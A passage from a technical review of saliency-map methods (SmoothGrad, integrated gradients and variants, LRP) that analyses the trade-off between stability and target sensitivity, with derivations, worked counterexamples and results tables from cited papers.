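VarGrad, a related method, returns the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Dividing that variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives each pixel's sampling error with almost no extra computation.

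### Sampling noise that looks like instability

In the stability section's example with 50 copies, fresh noise for each input hides an exact change of 0.04. A test that repeats that comparison 50 times and reports the largest change will typically report about 0.2, five times the exact change.

Fixing the random seed gives both inputs the same noise, which cuts the standard deviation of the recorded change from 0.1 to 0.03. But in a ReLU network, the sampled map still jumps whenever a noisy copy crosses a kink (by 1/50 in this example), so its Lipschitz ratio can be infinite.

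SmoothGrad's stability can be tested with a fixed seed or with fresh noise, and both versions are valid. A fixed seed comes closer to measuring the stability of the method, while fresh noise shows the stability users will experience if their software draws new noise each time. A published stability score is hard to interpret unless readers know which version produced it.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues explained small networks with at most 15 input features, compared each test input with ten neighbours, and recorded the largest change in the map. As they increased the number of copies, $n$, this change approached zero, levelling off at about 200 copies for SmoothGrad. They took the fall as evidence of robustness, but it must come from sampling error, because the stability of the exact map does not depend on $n$. Only the level at which the curve flattens reflects the exact map's stability.

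They also found that narrower noise needed fewer copies to reach a small change, although by their theorem the exact map becomes less stable as $s$ shrinks. The two results are compatible if the experiment mostly measured sampling error, which tends to be smaller for narrow noise.

With few copies, a single extreme gradient can also dominate the average. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, therefore average only the scores that fall within a confidence interval for the median. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the result shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. However, the method converges to the median gradient, which can be less stable than the mean. For $\max(0, x - 1)$, the median of the noisy gradients is 0 below the kink and 1 above it, so the result still jumps at the kink, whereas SmoothGrad smooths the jump out.

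### The stability guarantee

The exact SmoothGrad map cannot change arbitrarily fast if the gradient is bounded. Let $f$ be the target logit, let its gradient have length at most $M$ everywhere, and write $g_s(x)$ for the exact map. Moving the input in the direction of a unit vector $u$ has the same effect as moving the centre of the noise. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives

$$\frac{\partial g_s(x)}{\partial u} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla f(x + \epsilon)\, \frac{\epsilon \cdot u}{s^2} \right].$$

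The gradient inside the average has length at most $M$. The term $\epsilon \cdot u$ is a normal variable with standard deviation $s$, whose average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The map therefore changes by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{M}{s} \approx 0.80\, \frac{M}{s}$$

per unit of input change.

No smaller constant works for all such functions. The gradient of $f(x) = M|x|$ is $-M$ to the left of zero and $M$ to the right, so its exact SmoothGrad score is $M\,(2\Phi(x/s) - 1)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of this score at zero is exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,M/s$.

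Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues give the constant as $M/(2s)$, under the same conditions of a bounded gradient and equal noise on every feature. The example $M|x|$ contradicts this, since its constant is about $0.80M/s$. The contradiction remains if the sharp corner is rounded off slightly, which makes the function differentiable everywhere and barely changes the slope. The proof mistakenly equates the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, but in the convention it uses, the integral is twice that distance. Restoring the factor of 2 gives $M/s$, which is correct but a little larger than necessary.

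The printed constant does hold under a stronger condition. If all the gradients lie within $M/2$ of some fixed vector, the derivation above gives $0.40\,M/s$. The function $\max(0, x - 1)$ is an example, with gradients between 0 and 1.

The guarantee applies to the exact average, not to a sampled one. It also covers the variant that averages absolute values, because taking absolute values does not change a gradient's length. It does not cover maps scaled to length 1, because a very short map can change direction completely when its scores change only slightly.

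For images, the guarantee is weak. Two maps of length at most $M$ cannot be more than $2M$ apart, so the bound adds information only for perturbations shorter than about $2.5s$, or 0.38 when $s = 0.15$. Uniform noise of up to ±0.1 on each value of a 224 by 224 colour image is about 60 times as long. The constant does not depend on the number of features, as Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues point out, but the length of such noise increases with that number.

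### Measured effects on max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues proved a different result, which needs no bound on the gradient. Let $M_r(x)$ be the max-sensitivity of any attribution method at $x$ for radius $r$, and let $M_r^{\text{smooth}}(x)$ be its max-sensitivity after smoothing. Then

$$M_r^{\text{smooth}}(x) \le \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[ M_r(x + \epsilon) \big].$$

In the proof, all the noisy copies move by the same amount as the input. The change in the average map is no larger than the average size of the changes at the copies, and each of those changes is at most the max-sensitivity at that copy. The argument also works for a finite sample if the seed is fixed, but not if the noise is redrawn.

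Smoothing can still raise max-sensitivity at a particular input. For $\max(0, x - 1)$ with $r = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$, smoothing raises max-sensitivity from 0 to 0.09 at $x = 1.3$, where the gradient is constant nearby. At $x = 1.05$, close to the kink, it lowers max-sensitivity from 1 to 0.13.

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues averaged over 200 copies with uniform noise of up to ±0.2 on each pixel, instead of the usual Gaussian noise. They scaled the maps to length 1 and estimated max-sensitivity from 50 random perturbations of up to ±0.1. All the maps in this table include multiplication by the input, so the "gradient" rows are gradient times input:

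| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity for both methods. For the gradient, this corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.33 to 0.83. On MNIST without multiplication by the input, the gradient's max-sensitivity fell further, from 0.86 to 0.23.

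The theorem concerns unscaled maps, so the unchanged value of 1.15 on CIFAR-10 does not contradict it. Sampling error could explain the value. If the noisy gradients mostly cancel, their exact average is a short vector, and even with 200 copies the estimate may have an error of similar length. Scaling the maps to length 1 would then magnify that error. Repeating the test with a fixed seed would show whether sampling error is the reason.

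Changing the network can reduce sensitivity much more than smoothing does. In another test on MNIST, smoothing lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 2.32 to 1.82, while training the network to resist adversarial perturbations lowered it to 0.21. Unit-length maps are at most 2 apart, so these figures must come from unscaled maps, and part of the difference may reflect smaller gradients.

### Smoothing and faithfulness

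In these experiments, smoothing never increased the infidelity of the gradient or integrated gradients, even though it blurs the explanation. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the gradient's infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 without changing its max-sensitivity.

Yeh and colleagues show how this can happen with a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At the point (20, 11.9), the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that $b$ is irrelevant. Yet raising $b$ by 4 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide region gives a map close to (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this increase correctly. Although the gradient is more accurate for tiny changes, the smoothed map is more accurate for the large changes that infidelity tests usually make.

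Yeh and colleagues also varied the noise radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST. Max-sensitivity kept falling as the radius grew, while infidelity fell and then gradually rose. Moderate smoothing can thus improve both stability and faithfulness, but the radius that gave the most stable explanations did not give the most faithful ones.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which smoothing reduces infidelity. It bounds the infidelity of the smoothed map by the average infidelity of the original maps nearby, multiplied by

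$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} .$$

$C_2$ is small when the errors of neighbouring maps cancel. $C_1$ is small when the model's response to perturbations varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the size of the maps' errors. The theorem as printed allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below ¼. Wider noise makes the condition harder to meet because the model's responses differ more across the larger neighbourhood.

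### Differences between classes

For target sensitivity, the most useful property of SmoothGrad is that it is linear. If $G_s[f]$ is the exact map for the output $f$, then

$$G_s[S_A] - G_s[S_B] = G_s[S_A - S_B].$$

The difference between the smoothed maps for two logits is the smoothed map of the difference between those logits. Smoothing therefore removes any part of the logit difference that varies too quickly over the range of the noise.

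Suppose the difference contains a ripple with wavelength $\lambda$ in one feature. Smoothing multiplies the ripple's gradient by $e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/\lambda^2}$, which is 0.82 for a wavelength of $10s$, 0.45 for $5s$ and 0.007 for $2s$. The wavelength is measured along the value of a pixel, such as its brightness, not across positions in the picture. SmoothGrad can therefore preserve a thin whisker if the model's response to the brightness of the whisker's pixels is steady.

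This does not mean that smoothing always makes the maps for two classes more alike. Let $q$ be a ripple with a wavelength of $2s$ and a slope of 1 at zero. The table compares the maps for two pairs of logits at an input where every feature is zero:

| Logits | Gradient maps | Cosine similarity before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_A = x_1 + q(x_2)$, $S_B = x_1 - q(x_2)$ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 1.00 |
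| $S_A = x_1 + 3q(x_3)$, $S_B = x_2 + 3q(x_3)$ | (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Smoothing can help or harm target sensitivity, depending on the network. In the first pair, the ripple distinguishes the classes, so smoothing it away makes their maps almost identical. In the second, the classes share the ripple, and removing it makes their maps almost unrelated.

A sampled difference follows the same rule only if both maps use the same noise. If two classes had identical logits, their maps would be identical with the same noise but typically $\sqrt{2v/n}$ apart with separate noise, and that gap would register as target sensitivity in a difference test.

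### Evidence on target sensitivity

Maeß and colleagues varied $s$ on their ImageNet and MNIST networks. As $s$ increased, spectral stability rose and their sensitivity term fell, much as with γ in LRP. They tested four values of $s$ on ImageNet, and the best was 0.32 by the SSM, 0.1 by pixel-flipping and 0.03 by entropy. On MNIST, the SSM stayed at about 1.00 for every value of $s$.

The sweep is weak evidence that smoothing reduces target sensitivity, because the two spectral terms tend to move in opposite directions by construction. It also used only ten copies per map, so each map has a sampling error of about a third of the typical variation between noisy gradients. Repeating the sweep with several hundred copies would help separate the effect of the width from sampling error.

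*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence by comparing maps for two classes. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, SmoothGrad's maps changed more with the target class than Guided Backpropagation's did, but its map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals. The map may still be correct if it shows absolute values, because the dog's pixels may count against "tiger cat".

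They also measured the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the network VGG19. The distances for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were much larger than for Guided Backpropagation. But noise and larger scores can also increase the distance, as in other difference tests.

In a separate test, Deng and colleagues counted the pixels in the box around the labelled object, selected the same number of highest-scoring pixels from the map, and measured the share that fell inside the box. On VGG19, the share was 52% for SmoothGrad and 35% for the gradient. On ResNet-50, it was 54% and 37%. Smoothing therefore concentrates the map on the object, but the test cannot show whether it also makes the map more specific to the class, because the target is never switched.

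### Choosing the width

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that SmoothGrad's inventors recommended a noise width of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They chose it because the maps looked sharper. The range matters because many networks rescale their inputs, which changes how much noise a width of 0.1 represents.

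Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse smoothing as a filter in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Taking the gradient amplifies rapid variations in the model's output, while averaging over noise suppresses them, so the combination favours variations in a middle band. The formula for signed SmoothGrad implies that ripples with a wavelength of about $6.3s$ get the most weight, where $s$ is the noise width. Changing $s$ moves this band, so two widths can rank the same pixels differently without either map being wrong.

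Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend averaging squared gradients and choosing the width at which the filter best matches the frequencies in the classifier. One can choose the width this way for a whole data set, an image or a single pixel. They also propose combining maps from several widths.

The rule relies on a formula in which averaging squared gradients also suppresses rapid variations, which does not seem to hold for an average around a single input. The gradient of the ripple $\sin(\omega x)/\omega$ is $\cos(\omega x)$, and its square averages to about ½ over wide noise, however fast the ripple is, because squared values cannot cancel. Squaring also removes the signs and breaks the linearity that connects class differences to logit differences. The rule may still find useful widths in practice, but it does not optimise for stability or target sensitivity.

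Other researchers change how the smoothing works. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adapts the sampling to balance noise in the gradient against noise from the smoothing. The balance depends on a confidence level, which is still chosen empirically. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the network's hard on-off decisions with softened ones that have a closed formula. This method needs no random copies, so it avoids sampling error, but the softened network can still differ from the original.

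### Transformers

Smoothing may work less well on transformers. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) argues that input noise can shift attributions to other positions as they pass through attention layers, instead of only making them stronger or weaker. Averaging the shifted maps would blur a sharp feature across several positions. The paper also cites evidence that noisy copies of an input can fall outside the model's training data, which is a problem for any architecture.

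The stability guarantee is also harder to apply. Standard attention layers have no finite bound $M$ on their gradients if their inputs can be arbitrarily large. Normalisation layers can restore a bound, but it may be too large to be useful.

Wróbel and colleagues separate the part of the gradient that reflects how the vision transformer transforms its input from the part that produces grid-like artefacts, then average only the first part over the noisy copies. This is meant to stabilise the map without bringing the artefacts back.

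Measurements across architectures are still hard to interpret. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarked convolutional networks and vision transformers, and one measure of SmoothGrad's faithfulness ranged from −0.07 to 0.04 across eight networks. But the other methods also scored close to zero, so the measure may not distinguish good maps from bad ones.

The benchmark also measured a max-sensitivity of 73.5 for VarGrad on Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. The researchers suggest that noise pushes some image patches across the window boundaries. That seems unlikely, because a patch's window depends on its position, and adding noise to the pixels does not move the patch. A simpler possibility is that variances grow with the square of the gradient, so a network with large gradients would produce very large differences between unscaled VarGrad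 maps.

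## Testing integrated gradients

Each score in an integrated-gradients (IG) map is the product of two factors:

$$R^c_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\;\bar{g}^{\,c}_i(x),$$

where $\bar{g}^{\,c}_i$ is the average gradient of target $c$ along the line from the baseline to the input. The baseline $\bar{x}$ sets the first factor and the starting point of the line. The path determines which gradients enter the average, and the number of steps determines how accurately the software computes it. Only the average gradient depends on the target.

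### Stability with one feature and with many

As noted in the stability section, completeness makes the IG score equal $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$ when there is a single feature. The score therefore changes exactly as fast as the output. Unlike the gradient, it does not jump at a kink.

With several features, completeness gives this guarantee only for the sum of the scores. The individual scores can still jump, as the function $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ shows for two neighbouring inputs:

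| Baseline | Map at (1.01, 1) | Map at (1, 1.01) | Distance between maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.01, −1) | (0, 0) | 1.42 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.51, −1) | (0.49, −0.99) | 0.02 |

The output changes by only 0.01 between these inputs. With the zero baseline, the kink at $x_1 = x_2$ passes through the baseline, so the whole path lies on one side or the other. With the second baseline, the path crosses the kink just before it reaches (1, 1.01), so the average gradient changes little.

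The same problem affects every ReLU network without bias terms when the baseline is zero. The gradient of such a network is constant along the line from zero to the input, so IG equals gradient times input and is no more stable. Bias terms move the kinks away from the baseline, so the gradient can vary along the path and averaging it can change the result.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derived a bound for a model with one smooth unit, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. Per unit of input change, the IG map changes by at most

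$$\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - \bar{x}\| .$$

The first term comes from the change in the input factor. The second is the corresponding bound for the plain gradient, multiplied by half the distance to the baseline. For a ReLU, $H''$ has no finite bound, so the formula gives no guarantee, which agrees with the example above.

### Too few steps

According to Sarpong and Commey, IG typically uses 20 to 300 steps. With too few steps, the computed map can jump where the exact map does not. Suppose the software divides the path for $\max(0, x - 1)$ into ten equal steps and takes the gradient at the end of each. At $x = 1.11$, only the last point lies above the kink, and the computed score is 0.111. At $x = 1.12$, the last two points do, and the score is 0.224. The exact scores are 0.11 and 0.12. With 300 steps, each jump would be about 0.004.

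The completeness gap (the difference between the sum of the scores and $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$) helps to detect this error. At $x = 1.12$ the gap is 0.104, nearly as large as the exact score. In the table above, by contrast, the gap for the zero baseline is zero with any number of steps, so the jump from (1.01, −1) to (0, 0) is a real property of the method.

The map can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because errors in different features can cancel. For $\max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ at the point (1.12, 1.12), ten steps give (0.224, −0.224) instead of (0.12, −0.12), and the gap is zero. Doubling the number of steps is therefore a useful second check. If doubling changes the map for a fixed input about as much as perturbing the input does, the stability test is mostly measuring step error.

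Real networks make this harder because the output often changes within a short part of the path. In an example in *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), the prediction hardly changed along much of the straight line and then changed sharply near the baseline. Equal steps place few points where the output changes sharply. Maeß and colleagues computed IG's SSM with ten steps, so step error may have affected that result too.

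### The path

All paths between the same two endpoints give scores with the same sum, but the individual scores can differ. For $x_1 x_2$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the scores (½, ½). If $x_1$ rises to 1 first, the output stays at zero because $x_2$ is still zero. The output then changes only as $x_2$ rises, so the scores are (0, 1).

Myana and colleagues compared IG with two methods that use other paths. Blur IG starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Guided IG moves the features with small gradients first. The stability figures below are ranges of whole-map relative input stability over six ImageNet networks, and lower is better. The other columns give the FunnyBirds target-sensitivity score, where guessing scores about 0.5.

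| Method | Relative input stability | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 19–134 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Guided IG | 20–88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Blur IG | 6–12 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 12–102 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Blur IG was more stable than IG on all six networks, but its target-sensitivity scores were close to chance. It also did worse than IG on the FunnyBirds benchmark's completeness score, which measures whether a map finds all the relevant parts and only those, so its poor results on FunnyBirds may not be specific to switching targets. Guided IG was less stable than IG on four of the six networks and less target-sensitive on all three birds networks, so adapting the path to the gradients did not clearly help with either criterion.

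### The shared input factor

The factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ is the same for every target and can make maps for different classes look alike. Take two classes with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), an input of (10, 1) and a zero baseline:

| Map | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| IG | (20, 1) | (10, 2) | 0.99 |

Writing $h_i$ for the input factor, the cosine similarity between two IG maps is

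$$\frac{\sum_i h_i^2\, \bar{g}^A_i\, \bar{g}^B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2 (\bar{g}^A_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2 (\bar{g}^B_i)^2}} .$$

This is the similarity between the average gradients with each feature weighted by its squared distance from the baseline, so bright pixels dominate the comparison when the baseline is black. If the average gradients at those pixels have the same sign for both classes, the maps become more alike. If the weights for class B were (−1, 2), the similarity would instead fall from 0 to −0.97.

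The IG maps in the table are correct, since the model is linear and the first feature contributes most to both logits. The difference between the maps is (10, −1), so feature 1 favours A and feature 2 favours B. Reporting this difference, or the similarity between the average gradients without the input factor, makes the classes easier to distinguish.

A feature whose value equals the baseline gets zero attribution for every target. At the input (10, 0), the two IG maps become (20, 0) and (10, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1, although the classes weight the second feature differently. With the same model and input but a baseline of (5, 5), the maps are (10, −5) and (5, −10), and the similarity returns to 0.80. SSIM has a similar problem for photographs with a black background, because a window that is entirely zero in both maps counts as a perfect match.

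Sarpong and Commey describe a variant called expected gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from the training data. A dark pixel usually differs from some of these baselines, so it can receive a score. The input factor remains, but the method does not treat any single colour as absent information.

The baseline also affects what a comparison between two classes explains. The difference between the IG maps for A and B sums to

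$$\big(S_A(x) - S_B(x)\big) - \big(S_A(\bar{x}) - S_B(\bar{x})\big).$$

If the network scores B higher than A by 3 on a black baseline image and A higher than B by 2 on the photograph, the attributions in the difference map (A minus B) must sum to 5. A test of target sensitivity should therefore use the same baseline for both classes, because otherwise part of the change between the maps may come from the baseline.

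### Entropy-regularised IG

The variant that Myana and colleagues propose, mentioned in the stability section, is called entropy-regularised IG (ERIG) and drops the input factor. At each step along the path, it divides the change in the output among the features using the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at that step. These are the most even weights that still give a required amount of emphasis to features with large squared gradients. The temperature $\tau$ controls that emphasis, and the main experiments use $\tau = 3$. When the input changes, the map changes partly because the output responds differently along the path and partly because the weights shift. For networks with smooth gradients, Myana and colleagues prove that a bound on the second part shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$.

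In a random-perturbation test on 100 ImageNet images with a black baseline, ERIG's relative input stability was 4 to 84 times lower than IG's, depending on the network. On photographs of pets, ERIG's value was lower on four of five networks, but on the fifth, a vision transformer, it was 26.0, compared with 10.2 for IG.

Much of this stability may come from maps that are nearly uniform. As $\tau$ grows, every feature's weight approaches the same value, and ERIG approaches the uninformative map that divides the output evenly among the features. At $\tau = 3$, a feature with a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more weight than a feature with a gradient of zero.

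The noise estimates for ResNet101 suggest that its maps are close to this limit. The estimated standard deviation of the noise is about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ for ERIG and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for IG. ERIG's scores add up to the change in the output, so even if that change were only 0.1, the average score would be about $7 \times 10^{-7}$, over 150 times the noise estimate. Neighbouring pixels must therefore have almost equal scores. Such a map would still show a pattern when rescaled for display, and the pattern would still affect tests that use only the ranking of pixels, but a stability measure on the unscaled map mostly reflects the even background.

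An ablation supports the same conclusion. Myana and colleagues multiplied each weight by the sign of the gradient, which removes much of an even background by letting positive and negative contributions cancel. On ResNet101, relative input stability, where lower is better, rose from 1.1 to 41.6, compared with 30.3 for IG. The signed version was also less stable than the unsigned one on the other five networks, though still more stable than IG. Myana and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to gradients that change sign under small perturbations.

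They also tested ERIG with twelve baselines on two networks. These are the relative input stability values for eight of them:

| Baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All ones | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Mean of each colour channel | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Random uniform colour | 1.5 | 89.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Blurred image | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Image with shuffled windows | 47.5 | 49.9 |
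| Image with scrambled magnitudes | 29.8 | 2.7 |

Most baselines changed the result little on EVA-02, a vision transformer, and by at most a factor of about 2.6 on ResNet101. A few changed it enormously, sometimes on only one of the two networks. If software draws a new random baseline for each perturbed copy, the baseline and the input change together. These results do not directly show how sensitive plain IG is to its baseline. IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline and ERIG does not, so the effect on IG could well be larger.

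The FunnyBirds test is the paper's only experiment that explains two targets for the same input. ERIG scored 0.99 on ResNet-50, 0.96 on VGG16 and 0.95 on the vision transformer. It beat IG by less than 0.04 on every network, about as much as IG's score moved when Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks. The high scores also cast some doubt on the near-uniform reading, because a nearly uniform map would score about 0.5 on this test. Either the gradients on these networks are large enough to make the weights uneven, or some rescaling removed the background before scoring.

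### FRInGe

Martino and Tschiatschek replace the fixed baseline with a fixed prediction, the uniform distribution over classes. Their method, Fisher–Rao integrated gradients (FRInGe), starts at the image and changes it gradually so that the model's class probabilities approach that distribution. The probabilities are meant to follow the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. FRInGe then adds up the target logit's gradients along the resulting path through image space, and the image at the end of the path serves as the baseline.

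This avoids choosing a colour arbitrarily, but both the path and its endpoint now depend on the input. A small perturbation to the input can change them, which is another possible source of instability in the map.

To measure stability, Martino and Tschiatschek drew ten random perturbations of up to ±0.02 for each of 64 images per network. They scaled the maps to length 1 and divided the distance between them by the length of the noise. Their "Max Sensitivity" is therefore closer to a Lipschitz ratio than to max-sensitivity as defined earlier, but lower is still better. The table gives medians, along with the completeness gap of FRInGe's own path as a share of the change in the logit:

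| Network | IG | FRInGe | FRInGe's completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 1% |
| VGG-19 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.114 | 42% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 18% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.090 | 0.138 | 21% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.038 | 0.108 | – |

FRInGe was slightly more stable than IG on ResNet-18, about as stable on VGG-19, and less stable on the other four networks. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a length of about 4.5, so the ResNet-152 figures correspond to a cosine similarity between the original and perturbed maps of about 0.92 for IG and 0.81 for FRInGe.

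FRInGe did at least as well as IG only on the two networks where its completeness gap was about 1%. Step error may therefore explain part of its instability on the larger ResNets, though with so few networks the pattern could be a coincidence. Repeating the test with shorter steps would help settle this but would take a lot of computing time, since FRInGe already takes 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

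All the experiments explain only the class that the model ranks first, so they do not test target sensitivity. FRInGe uses the same path for every target, so maps for different targets still share the change in each pixel at each step as a factor. But the final maps no longer have one common multiplier, because the gradients and the pixel changes vary from step to step. FRInGe-B, a version that needs less computation, builds its path from the probability of the target against all other classes. Switching the target therefore also changes the path and its endpoint, and a comparison of two maps would mix the effects of these changes with the effect of the target itself.

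### Adversarial training

Changing the model can also improve stability. Adversarial training teaches the model to correctly classify images with small perturbations chosen to raise its loss. Bhusal and colleagues trained networks normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an extra block that blurs an early layer's activations. They compared gradient and IG maps on 1,000 test images from each of three data sets, using only images that all three versions classified correctly.

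When they added Gaussian noise without changing the prediction, the maps of the normally trained networks had the lowest SSIM. Adversarial training raised it, and blurring the activations raised it further. Relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, got worse under adversarial training. Each cell below gives the result for normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with blurring:

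| Data set | Gradient | IG | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 90% / 80% / 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 91% / 81% / 81% |
| ImageNette | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 96% / 71% / 67% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy drops substantially, especially on ImageNette. Some differences in stability are too small to interpret. For example, the paper gives 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another for IG on CIFAR-10 with blurring.

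Bhusal and colleagues see a trade-off between stability under input changes and stability relative to output changes. Part of this trade-off may come from how the measures are defined. Relative output stability divides the change in the attribution map by the change in the logits. If adversarial training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the logits to a third, relative output stability gets 50% worse, even though the map has become more stable.

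Adversarial training also made the maps sparser. More near-zero regions tend to raise SSIM, because two empty windows match, but they can worsen relative output stability, which divides each feature's change by its original score. This division may also explain why IG looks less stable than the gradient on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, since IG's input factor gives low scores to pixels close to the baseline.

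Adversarial training raised SSIM without clearly reducing faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels. After adversarial training, IG's faithfulness score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, and fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion-MNIST. They explained only the predicted class, so it remains unclear whether adversarial training also changes how much the maps depend on the target.

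## Whether the two criteria trade off, and how to choose a setting

People who say that stability and target sensitivity trade off may mean that no method can have both, that adjusting a method to improve one worsens the other, or that more stable methods tend to be less target-sensitive. The evidence differs for each claim.

### Can a method have both?

An explanation can be both stable and target-sensitive. In the linear model from the first section, each class's gradient map is the same at every input, and the maps differ between classes exactly as the weights do.

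The definitions of the two criteria don't put them in conflict for nonlinear models either. Stability limits how much each class's map changes when the input changes, but not how much the maps for two classes differ. If neither map changes by more than $m$ within some radius of the input, their difference changes by at most $2m$, so stable maps also make comparisons between classes more reliable.

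Any conflict between stability and target sensitivity has to come from the model. If $S_A = |x|$ and $S_B = 0$, the correct gradient difference is −1 just below zero and 1 just above it, and no stable map can reproduce both values. This conflict is between stability and faithfulness, and it affects target sensitivity only when the part of the model that changes quickly is also the part that separates the classes.

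### Adjusting one method

When Maeß and colleagues raised γ in LRP or the smoothing width $s$ in SmoothGrad, spectral stability rose and their sensitivity term fell. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the definitions of the two terms nearly force them to move in opposite directions.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They divided the layers of VGG-13 into four groups, from the first convolutions to the dense layers at the top, and gave each group its own γ. They tried six values from 0 to 10 for each group and tested all 1,296 combinations with and without merging the batch-normalisation layers. They measured target sensitivity with the random-logit test and stability with average sensitivity, which is like max-sensitivity but averages over the perturbations.

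Stability depended mainly on γ in the first three convolutions, and the random-logit score depended mostly on γ in the dense layers. On this network, at least, one can use a high γ near the input to reduce noise and a low γ near the output to keep the explanations for different classes distinct. Using the same γ in every layer unnecessarily couples the two criteria.

These results are averages over the settings of the other groups, which can hide interactions. For example, if the dense layers use γ = 10, the maps for different classes are probably already so similar that changing γ in the convolutional layers makes little difference. Including such combinations in the averages understates the effect of the convolutional layers on target sensitivity.

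The grid search also casts some doubt on the ImageNet sweep by Maeß and colleagues, which varied γ only in the first three blocks of VGG-16. In roughly the same layers of VGG-13, γ had little effect on the random-logit score. The fall in their sensitivity term may therefore mostly reflect shorter maps. Some of the loss of sensitivity may still be real, since their example heatmaps look less class-specific at γ = 0.3.

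No comparable test exists for SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues varied the width of the noise but did not switch the target. Smoothing can make the maps for two classes either more alike or less alike, so there is no general reason to expect a trade-off in one direction.

### Comparing methods

Pahde and colleagues also scored three backward rules on networks trained on ImageNet. The first rule applies the z⁺ rule in every layer and is also known as Excitation Backprop. The other two use the ε-rule in the dense layers, with either the z⁺ rule or the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) in the convolutions. Each cell gives the average sensitivity, then the similarity between the maps for the true class and a random class. Lower is better for both. All the networks have merged batch normalisation.

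| Network | z⁺ throughout | z⁺, then ε in dense layers | αβ, then ε in dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.21 / 0.54 | 0.34 / 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 / 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.33 / 1.00 | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.17 / 0.89 | 0.19 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.44 |

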